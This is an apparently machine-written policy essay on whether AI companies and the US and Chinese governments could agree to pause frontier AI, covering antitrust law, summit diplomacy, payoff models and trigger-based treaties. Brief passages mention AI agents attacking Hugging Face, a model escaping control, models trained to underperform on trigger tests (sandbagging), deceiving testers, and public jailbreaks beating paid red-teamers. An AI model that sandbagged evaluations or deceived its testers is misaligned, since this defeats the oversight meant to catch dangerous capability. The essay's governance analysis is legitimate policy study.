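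The delays may have slowed development, but they have been too small to offset the acceleration that Amodei gives as his reason for pacing.

### The antitrust problem

Any company may slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to slow down raises antitrust problems. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output much like one to fix prices, because scarcity raises prices. A joint pause would limit what AI companies produce, and its purpose would be to stop them from competing to improve their products.

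A safety motive may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous.

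Authorities have also acted against agreements to slow down technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A court might distinguish a pause meant to make AI safer from agreements that kept cars dirtier, but a company's lawyers can't promise that it will.

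Even public hints carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, an American advertising company, because its chief executive had signaled on a call with investors that the company would stop a price war if its rival did. An AI executive who says in public "we will stop if they stop" is making an offer that looks rather similar, though it concerns safety instead of price.

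Amodei recognises that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Justice Department could help by stating in a letter that it won't sue, but state governments and customers could still sue, and customers can claim triple damages. Congress could block all of these suits by passing an exemption. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust suits. Presidents have mainly used the act to increase supplies, so using it to hold back AI would be new.

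Much of what the companies have proposed doesn't need an antitrust waiver, as critics of a waiver can point out. The companies can generally share accident reports, compare testing methods and publish common standards, as long as they don't use safety talks as a cover for agreeing on prices or release dates. They can also lobby together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to government from antitrust liability since 1961. A waiver matters for the central promise of a pause, that each company will hold back if the others do.

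A law that imposes the same wait on everyone avoids the problem, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything with one another. This is a strong practical argument for Amodei's November proposal over a private deal. But relying on a law also makes the slowdown depend on Congress, which had passed no such law by the end of November.

### Who can press the companies?

Employees probably have the most direct leverage, because frontier developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's researchers also seem to have influenced its decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra.

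But staff can use the same power to protect their company's success. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The employees' shares would have been worth much less if the company had collapsed. It is unclear how many of those who signed the July letter would still support a pause if it lasted long enough to threaten the value of their shares.

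Investors could express their views more publicly once Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but shareholders still elect most companies' boards and can sell their shares. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

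Investors didn't seem to mind the November announcement. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but closed up 15.9% at $106.45 on the day of the essay. The rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy them. The price at least shows that a six-week delay didn't frighten investors when products were still arriving on time. They could react very differently to a year's delay with no new products to sell.

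Funds that own shares in several AI companies have a better reason to support a joint slowdown than a single company's founders do. If one company takes customers from another, such a fund loses on one holding and gains on the other, while a catastrophe would hurt all its holdings. But these funds rarely tell companies what to build, and a fund that arranged a slowdown among its holdings would also face antitrust problems.

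Customers have less leverage over the race itself. A bank can refuse to buy a model that leaks data, but it has little reason to refuse a better model just because its developer is racing. If one company holds back a release, its customers can switch to a competitor.

Insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, but this only discourages harm that a company would have to pay for. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI law should leave existing liability in place, which would preserve this pressure. The pressure works best for moderate accidents. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so neither it nor its insurer has a financial reason to take full account of a disaster that would bankrupt them both.

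### Are they asking for protection?

Some critics think the companies want regulation because it would shut out competitors, a danger known as regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He argues that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

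Amodei's proposal only partly fits this charge. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally want the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also mostly affect the company with the most advanced model, since it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A small company far behind the frontier would not have to wait, and could catch up a little while the leaders waited.

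Le Pogam has a stronger argument about who writes the rules. The choice of measure alone could favour one company. If regulators adopted perplexity per token without correcting for how each company splits text into tokens, Anthropic would reach the limit sooner than OpenAI, which proposed the measure. OpenAI may not have intended this, and Pachocki himself lists comparison between companies as a difficulty. Regulators would still need their own experts to notice the problem, and many of the people who understand these measurements work for the companies.

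It is also unclear how much restraint the companies would accept if everyone joined in. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that included China would address only the first. Mowshowitz has asked him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes he would not.

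## Will Washington and Beijing agree to slow down?

A pause covering every relevant party would have to bind Chinese developers, which only the Chinese government can do. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but by early December they had not agreed to anything that would slow AI development.

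### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. The Trump administration's talks began in New York in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on economics and trade.

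Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments' lists of results describe almost the same outcome on AI. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026".

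Whether the November exchange took place depends on whether the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen counts. The Korea Times took the date to mean that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The two sides did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by early December there was no public sign of a separate session between officials. Trade moved faster, with a new Board of Trade holding its first meeting by video on 13 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

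The incident channel also seems to have been unfinished. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the governments were still setting it up. He expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

The main result of the Shenzhen meeting, a promise about military AI, rests on Bessent's word. He told CNBC in an interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and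 make sure that AI always remains under human control. Both accounts may be accurate.

The two governments also have not explained how the promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower, clearer principle in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

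Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Outcome | Does it limit AI development? |
| --- | --- |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (Washington, September) | No |
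| Channel for AI incidents (Washington, September) | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen, November, by the American account) | No. It concerns how armed forces use AI. |
| "Joint guardrails" (announced by Trump after Shenzhen) | Unknown, because neither government has published any terms |

The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14–15 December. The Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that Xi will attend. On 4 December, however, Trump told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, according to *Τραμπ*, on the Greek site myportal.gr. A G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely even if Xi attends. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that American officials had cut the agenda and saw the summit mainly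 as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

### Why Washington refuses to brake

Trump's main reason for not slowing down is that the United States is winning. After the September summit he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead of China by at least a year, perhaps two (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). By most measurements, the lead is four to nine months. He also said that a leader doesn't open up its technology to its rival, a position that would rule out most kinds of inspection.

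Trump's claim about the lead is a poor argument against slowing down. A year at half speed would set American developers back six months, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would shrink to six to 18 months. His case for keeping up the pace is stronger if the lead is actually smaller.

He has other reasons too. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he conceded that it had some bad elements.

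Bessent told CNBC that AI attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American developers to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had prevented his team from using them to defend the company, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The second claim is more reasonable, because defenders do need models about as good as the attackers'. But it is an argument against the United States slowing down alone, and a joint slowdown would also hold back the Chinese models that worry him.

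At home, the administration has relied on the companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't limit how fast or how far the companies may develop AI, so it contains no limit that Beijing could match.

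Trump's language changed during the autumn. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Eight weeks later he said that the technology might be "too super" and promised guardrails with Xi. KJZZ reports that growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But he also said on 20 November that whoever wins the AI race wins, so he may only be sounding more careful while continuing to race.

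Members of his administration disagree about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to Chinese companies, while Bessent is more hawkish. But both positions are compatible with American developers going as fast as they can, so the disagreement doesn't help a pause.

The demand for an actual halt comes from Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Senator Mark Kelly, also a Democrat, introduced two bills in June with the more modest aim of preserving human judgement in the use of military AI. Neither has passed. Congress could not negotiate a pause with Beijing, but it could pass a law that limited American companies if China accepted the same limits.

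### Why Beijing distrusts a slowdown

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. The piece explains that they objected because Amodei combined pacing with measures to preserve the democracies' lead, so a slowdown that bound both countries on his terms would freeze the race while the Americans were still ahead.

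The piece adds that China is building power stations much faster than the United States and can connect data centres to the grid without a political fight. A Chinese official who expects these advantages to matter more each year would think this a bad time to accept a ceiling. On that view, China is the rising side in Powell's terms, and by agreeing to a pause it would give up its rise in return for promises.

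Official statements fit this reading. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the Washington summit that fairness between the two countries includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese-sponsored supplement). He was speaking about the whole relationship, but that principle is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep one side's lead as large as possible. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

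Beijing wants chips from Washington more than anything else. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests in September. Instead, on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks that China's priority is to stop the spiral of new controls. Beijing has leverage too, because it can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. So far both governments have used these threats in their quarrel over trade and technology, and neither has publicly offered to withdraw one in exchange for restraint in AI.

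Xi has called several times for AI to stay under human control. This is an easy position to take, since few governments would argue for the opposite, and he has not named any kind of development that should stop to preserve that control. His statements may still be useful, because Chinese officials who want limits can quote their own president, and American negotiators can ask what he thinks human control requires. On 28 September Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's approval of the new dialogue.

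In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Members who joined to get more access to AI are unlikely to vote to slow its development. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The China AI Safety and Development Association might be a better partner for technical talks. It is a network of Chinese research institutions, formed in 2025, that deals with its foreign counterparts.

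### A ladder of possible agreements

Amodei told the Security Council in September that governments should first agree on something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, which require the least trust.

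The table arranges these and other proposals roughly from the easiest to the hardest and applies the three conditions for a window.

| Step | Do both prefer it? | Can they check it? | Can they bind their side? | Would it limit development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on making biological weapons with AI | Almost certainly | Hardly | Governments yes, terrorists no | Only if it covers which models developers may release |
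| Warnings of serious incidents | Yes | Partly, when an incident crosses a border | Yes, if companies must report to them | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Apparently | No | Yes | No |
| Common tests before release | Possibly | Partly | Beijing yes. Washington needs a law or the companies' consent. | A little, if a failed test delays a release |
| Counting advanced chips | Unclear | Yes, apart from older and smuggled chips | Probably | Not by itself |
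| Ceiling on the largest training runs | No sign of it | Not yet, but probably with chip records and monitoring | Beijing yes. Washington probably needs a law. | Yes |
| Limit on the speed of self-improvement | No sign of it | Not yet | As above | Yes |
| Full pause | No | Only for large training runs | As above | Yes |

The early steps are hard to police, but this matters less than it would for a pause, because a government gains little by cheating on them. A state that hides an accident avoids some embarrassment but doesn't pull ahead in the race.

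A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would add little to existing law. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids such weapons however a country makes them. The convention has no inspectors. The ban would be more useful if it required developers to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and to withhold any that could. It would then restrict the open models that Chinese companies release, which nobody can recall. Beijing might object to that, but it has no obvious interest in helping terrorists make biological weapons, so this may be the most promising route to a first real limit.

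Incident warnings work only if the other government takes the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. OpenAI's leaders took months to understand what their own agents were doing, so a government could unknowingly break a promise to report incidents promptly.

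Counting chips would do the most to make the later steps possible, but either government might refuse. A complete registry would show Washington how many American chips Chinese companies had smuggled, and Beijing would expect sanctions to follow. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would reduce that fear. On the American side, Trump's reluctance to "open it up" may be the bigger obstacle, although a chip count would reveal little.

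The last three steps in the table fail the first condition, so better inspection technology would not be enough to secure them.

The early steps may not lead to the later ones. The superpowers agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later, but the Cuban missile crisis had given them reasons to want both, so the hotline may have contributed nothing to the treaty. Easy agreements can also reduce the pressure for harder ones by letting leaders show that they have acted.

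### What analysts expect

The Brussels Times piece concludes from the Washington summit that "neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down". It predicts that the two powers will manage their own incidents with each other while each leads a group of other countries.

Others leave the possibility open. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the summit, adds that readers shouldn't count them out either. After the May meeting, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that regular contact between the two countries' officials and militaries could make the new stability more durable. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the two sides may build trust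 by starting with something easy, such as farm trade.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem. Wang and Chen expect better relations, but neither predicts limits on AI development. Better relations would make a deal easier to negotiate, but the two governments could get on well for years and keep racing.

### What could change the answer

A side that expects to win has less reason to want a joint pause, and the earlier payoff example can show how much less. The payoffs are the same as before: 100 for a safe win, −100 for a safe defeat, −500 for a catastrophe and 40 for a joint pause. If a side puts its own chance of winning at v and the risk of catastrophe at q, then racing against its rival brings it, on average,

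(1 − q)(200v − 100) − 500q.

It prefers a joint pause when this is less than 40.

| Own estimated chance of winning | Risk above which it prefers a joint pause |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 6.9% |
| 80% | 3.6% |
| 70% or less | Any risk at all |

A president who is sure of winning and sees almost no danger does not meet the first condition, however good the inspections are. He could change his mind if the danger looked greater or victory less certain. If American confidence fell from 100% to 80%, a 4% risk would be enough to change his mind. A shrinking lead could therefore make Washington more willing to talk, unless it made Beijing equally confident. If both governments thought they had a 90% chance of winning, at least one would be badly wrong, but each would still need to see a risk of about 7% before it wanted to stop.

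**A change of leaders** could make a pause more or less likely. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. A pause may need to last longer than that, so an agreement that depends on their friendship is a weak basis for one. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times, thinks the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections did not change Trump's approach to China. A Democratic successor might take the risks of AI more seriously and trust Beijing less. Xi is 73 and has no announced successor, so Washington also has to guess who would be responsible for keeping China's promises after him.

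**A serious incident in China** might do more for an agreement than another in the United States. Beijing could treat the Hugging Face attack as an American company's failure, but it would find that harder if a Chinese model escaped its developer's control. The effect would depend largely on whether Chinese officials admitted the incident, because an AI incident inside one company's network, unlike Chernobyl, would leave no fallout for neighbours to detect. Liao expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophic error "forces everyone to reconsider".

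**Pressure from other countries** has had little effect so far. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. Neither Trump nor Xi took it up. European law already provides for model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds, so it could serve as a draft for a wider agreement. But as the Brussels Times piece observes, rules without leverage achieve little, and Europe makes few of the models it regulates.

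Other countries have some leverage over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments are unlikely to use this leverage against Washington, because they depend on it for protection. They would be essential partners in a deal, though, because a chip registry would have to track chips from their factories to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Britain, which has called for a global pact on AI, will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and will be able to put the subject on the agenda.

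## Can a window be recognised and prepared for in advance?

A shrinking lead, a new president or an accident in China could make both the US and Chinese governments willing to stop, perhaps for only a few months. People who want a pause want to see such a moment coming and have an agreement ready to sign. Seeing it coming is harder than preparing the agreement, because past windows look much clearer now than they did at the time.

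### The hindsight problem

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some of them how the war ended, giving different people different endings. They tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than people who hadn't heard it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone who knows that the superpowers signed a test ban in August 1963 will have the same trouble judging how likely it was in June.

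False alarms are a problem too. Suppose that one year in 20 contains a real window, and that the warning signs appear in 80% of those years but also in 20% of ordinary ones. Over a century, the signs would appear in four of the five years with a window and in 19 of the 95 without. So when the signs appear, the chance of a real window is only about 17%.

People who keep announcing a last chance also lose credibility. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited their essay when that deadline arrived. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues say the UN's climate science panel should openly challenge such deadlines. The Bennett School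 (2021), a public policy institute at Cambridge, warns that they can provoke "cry-wolf responses".

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments are losing their ability to restrain AI, but sets no deadline. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett instead lists developments that would make restraint harder and judges whether each could be undone. This is more useful than a date, because people can check whether those developments are happening.

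### Four things to watch

The indicators below follow from the three conditions for a window.

| Indicator | Condition it bears on | Sign of opening | Sign of closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' stated beliefs about the risk | Both sides prefer joint restraint | Both name a kind of development that should stop, and give something up to stop it | Either becomes more confident of winning safely |
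| The measured lead | Both sides prefer joint restraint | Neither government can be confident that time favours it | Measurements agree that one side is gaining quickly |
| The share of compute that inspectors could monitor | They can check compliance | Too few chips remain untracked for a dangerous training run | Untracked chips multiply, or dangerous runs need fewer of them |
| Legal authority to stop a training run | Someone can bind each side | An agency gets the power to order a halt and rehearses using it | A new law or court ruling removes the power |

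Stated beliefs are easy to observe but unreliable. In 1968 President Johnson seemed willing to ban missiles with several warheads but avoided saying so, and an outsider who relied on his statements would have missed this apparent willingness. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as admitting inspectors or delaying a valuable project, are better evidence than expressions of concern. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had taken either step by early December 2026.

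The American lead matters because governments' incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the gap between the top two countries, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out. Measurements differ on whether the lead is growing, so it isn't a clear sign for or against a window.

The share of compute that inspectors can monitor can be misleading even when the figures are right. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, inspectors can monitor 95% of them, and a dangerous training run needs 30,000. The 500,000 untracked chips could support about 17 such runs at once. A year later the world has 20 million chips and inspectors can monitor 97%. The monitored share has risen, but so has the number of untracked chips, to 600,000. If better methods have cut the requirement to 10,000 chips, the untracked chips could support 60 runs. Barnett makes the same point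 about absolute numbers. Governments should therefore compare the number of untracked chips with the number a dangerous run needs.

Legal authority is the easiest to track, because legislatures and courts mostly work in public. The Chinese government can already order a Chinese developer to stop, but as of early December, Congress had not given any American agency a clear power to do so.

Some of these changes are much easier to reverse than others. Barnett thinks a government's refusal to admit inspectors and AI companies' political influence are both reversible. He thinks it would be difficult to track chips again once they had spread widely. He considers it almost impossible to undo better training methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, whose developer might keep a hidden copy.

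Political willingness can return after it disappears, but the ability to check compliance may not, which is a strong reason to work on verification even in years when no leader wants a pause. Willingness may also be hard to recover, though, since Barnett expects society's growing dependence on AI to be difficult to reverse.

### Standing ready

War mediators face a similar timing problem. Zartman (2001), in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, argues that the parties to a conflict settle only when each finds it can't get a satisfactory result on its own. He calls this a ripe moment. By his standard, the AI race isn't ripe, because both governments still expect to gain from it.

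Ripeness is hard to predict. Critics call the theory circular, and people who have made forecasts with such theories have been wrong in both directions. In his chapter of the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), Zartman accepted that scholars needed better ways to recognise a ripe moment. But he advised mediators who don't find one to help produce it or stand ready for it, and they can stand ready without knowing when it will come.

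American arms control experts began preparing more than a decade before the ABM Treaty of 1972. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. No two countries had ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and models, and the experts who developed these had unusual influence.

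In the late 1950s and early 1960s, strategists, economists and scientists around Harvard, MIT and RAND developed the idea that both superpowers would be safer if neither could gain by striking first. This led them to the odd conclusion that defending cities against missiles could be dangerous, because a country with good defences might attack first and hope to survive the weakened retaliation. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the general approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Unlike campaigners for disarmament, they wanted to make war less likely even if both sides kept their weapons.

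Some of these experts took the ideas into government, including Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Others explained them to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Soviet leaders were slow to accept the ideas. When Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967 that missile defences would drive the arms race, Kosygin angrily replied that defence was moral. Five years later, the two governments agreed to limit missile defences.

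Adler concludes that one country's experts developed the ideas, their government adopted them as its negotiating position, and the Soviet Union then came to share enough of them for a treaty. The experts belonged to several factions with common opponents, and one expert, Donald Brennan, later became a leading critic of the treaty. AI specialists might likewise influence policy without agreeing on everything.

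It is hard to say how much the ideas contributed, because both governments also doubted that missile defences would work and disliked their cost. The same theory also counted against missiles with several warheads but failed to stop them. Prepared ideas probably gave the two sides something to agree on once they had other reasons to want a deal. For AI, Finke suggests starting modestly by surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks worry them most and which remedies look promising. He expects contradictory answers but thinks the survey could reveal unexpected common ground.

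### Agreeing on a trigger

Governments that don't want a pause now could still agree to one that begins when something specific happens. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for safeguards. A company or regulator names a "tripwire capability", such as the ability to give many people the expertise to make weapons of mass destruction, and requires burdensome precautions only for models that have it.

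Many AI companies have made such promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a key part of the companies' safety policies, some of which call for a halt to development at a "critical" level of risk. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 companies, gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, and gave eight 25% or less. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that the thresholds are vague and companies generally don't specify the tests that would detect when a model has crossed one.

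A trigger has to come some distance before the danger. Suppose models gain v points a month on a test, developers run the test every T months, it takes S months to confirm a result and stop, and the test can understate a model's ability by E points. The trigger should then be at least

v(T + S) + E

points below the dangerous level. If v is 1, T is 3, S is 2 and E is 4, the margin is nine points. If AI-assisted research doubles the rate of progress, the margin has to be 14. A threshold that looked cautious when negotiators chose it could therefore be too late by the time a model reached it.

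Someone must also declare that a model has crossed the threshold, which its developer has a reason to delay and a rival has a reason to hurry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of government AI safety institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of compute and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post about the same plan, suggests, as an example, requiring developers to show that the risk of losing control of a model is below 0.002% a year, the figure it gives as the standard for nuclear reactors.

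Nobody could demonstrate by experience alone that the yearly risk was below 0.002%. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need about 150,000 model-years without a failure. Developers could reach that total quickly by running many copies, but identical copies could share a flaw that appears only in new circumstances. The institutes would have to rely on judgement, and governments would have to agree in advance to accept it.

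### Why agree before anyone knows who is ahead?

Suppose a halt would leave the leading country 30 points worse off and the other 50 points better off. A country that knows it is ahead will refuse. But if each country thinks it is as likely to be ahead as behind when the halt is triggered, each expects to gain 10 points on average, and both should sign an agreement in advance.

This works only if the countries are really uncertain about which of them is ahead. With these payoffs, a country that puts its chance of being ahead above 62.5% would refuse to sign, and President Trump talks as if the American chance is much higher. Trigger agreements may suit the leading American companies better, because none of them can be sure which will reach a threshold first.

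### From trigger to resumption

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement while no model is close to the trigger. In the sequence below, the five-year term, the two-year extension and the gradual increases come from Finke's proposal. The other details are invented.

1. The trigger is a model that can complete, without help, half of a secret set of AI research tasks that would each take a skilled person a month. Every frontier developer tests its best model each quarter while inspectors watch.
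2. An American company's model completes 54% of the tasks. A panel of two Americans, two Chinese and three people from other countries has two weeks to confirm the result by majority vote, so neither government can block it.
3. The panel confirms it. Within a week, both governments stop all training runs above an agreed size. Older models stay in service, but the company can't use the new one for AI research, and inspectors monitor the computers that hold it.
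4. During the first year, the panel proposes conditions for resuming. One is that developers can reliably detect a model that is deceiving its testers. Both governments have to accept the conditions.
5. Developers meet the conditions in the third year. The panel triples the permitted size of training runs and examines the resulting models before it allows another increase.
6. If the governments still haven't agreed on conditions after five years, they can extend the limit for two more or let it end.

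Either government could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to compete. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the signatories could resume before that country overtook them.

The fourth step has the least precedent. Finke examined the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, battleships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose, and most instead deal mainly with how a state can leave.

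### How triggers fail

A party that is close to a threshold can move it. Two months after the review came out, Anthropic, one of the four companies that scored highest for their policies on halting development, dropped its promise to pause. Some thresholds can move without anyone rewriting them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a serious threat. That condition becomes harder to meet once another company's model could enable the same threat.

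Tests can also miss what they are meant to detect. Finke describes an attempt to make an AI system resist misuse, in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from it. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could also train its model to do badly on the trigger test, or never submit its best model.

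A known trigger also gives everyone a reason to hurry. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, much as the nuclear powers rushed through tests before the 1958 moratorium. Negotiators could reduce the advantage of rushing by limiting purchases and training runs from the day they sign. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can also spend its last months preparing to race.

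### Acting at the wrong time

A weak deal can use up the political will for a strong one. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, fallout decreased and so did public pressure. Governments didn't complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never come into force. However, it isn't clear that a stronger treaty was possible in 1963, because the signatories couldn't agree on inspections.

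A broken pause can leave the parties less willing to try again. In March 1962, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Distrust seems to have made him more selective about what to stop, but he still agreed to the limited test ban in 1963.

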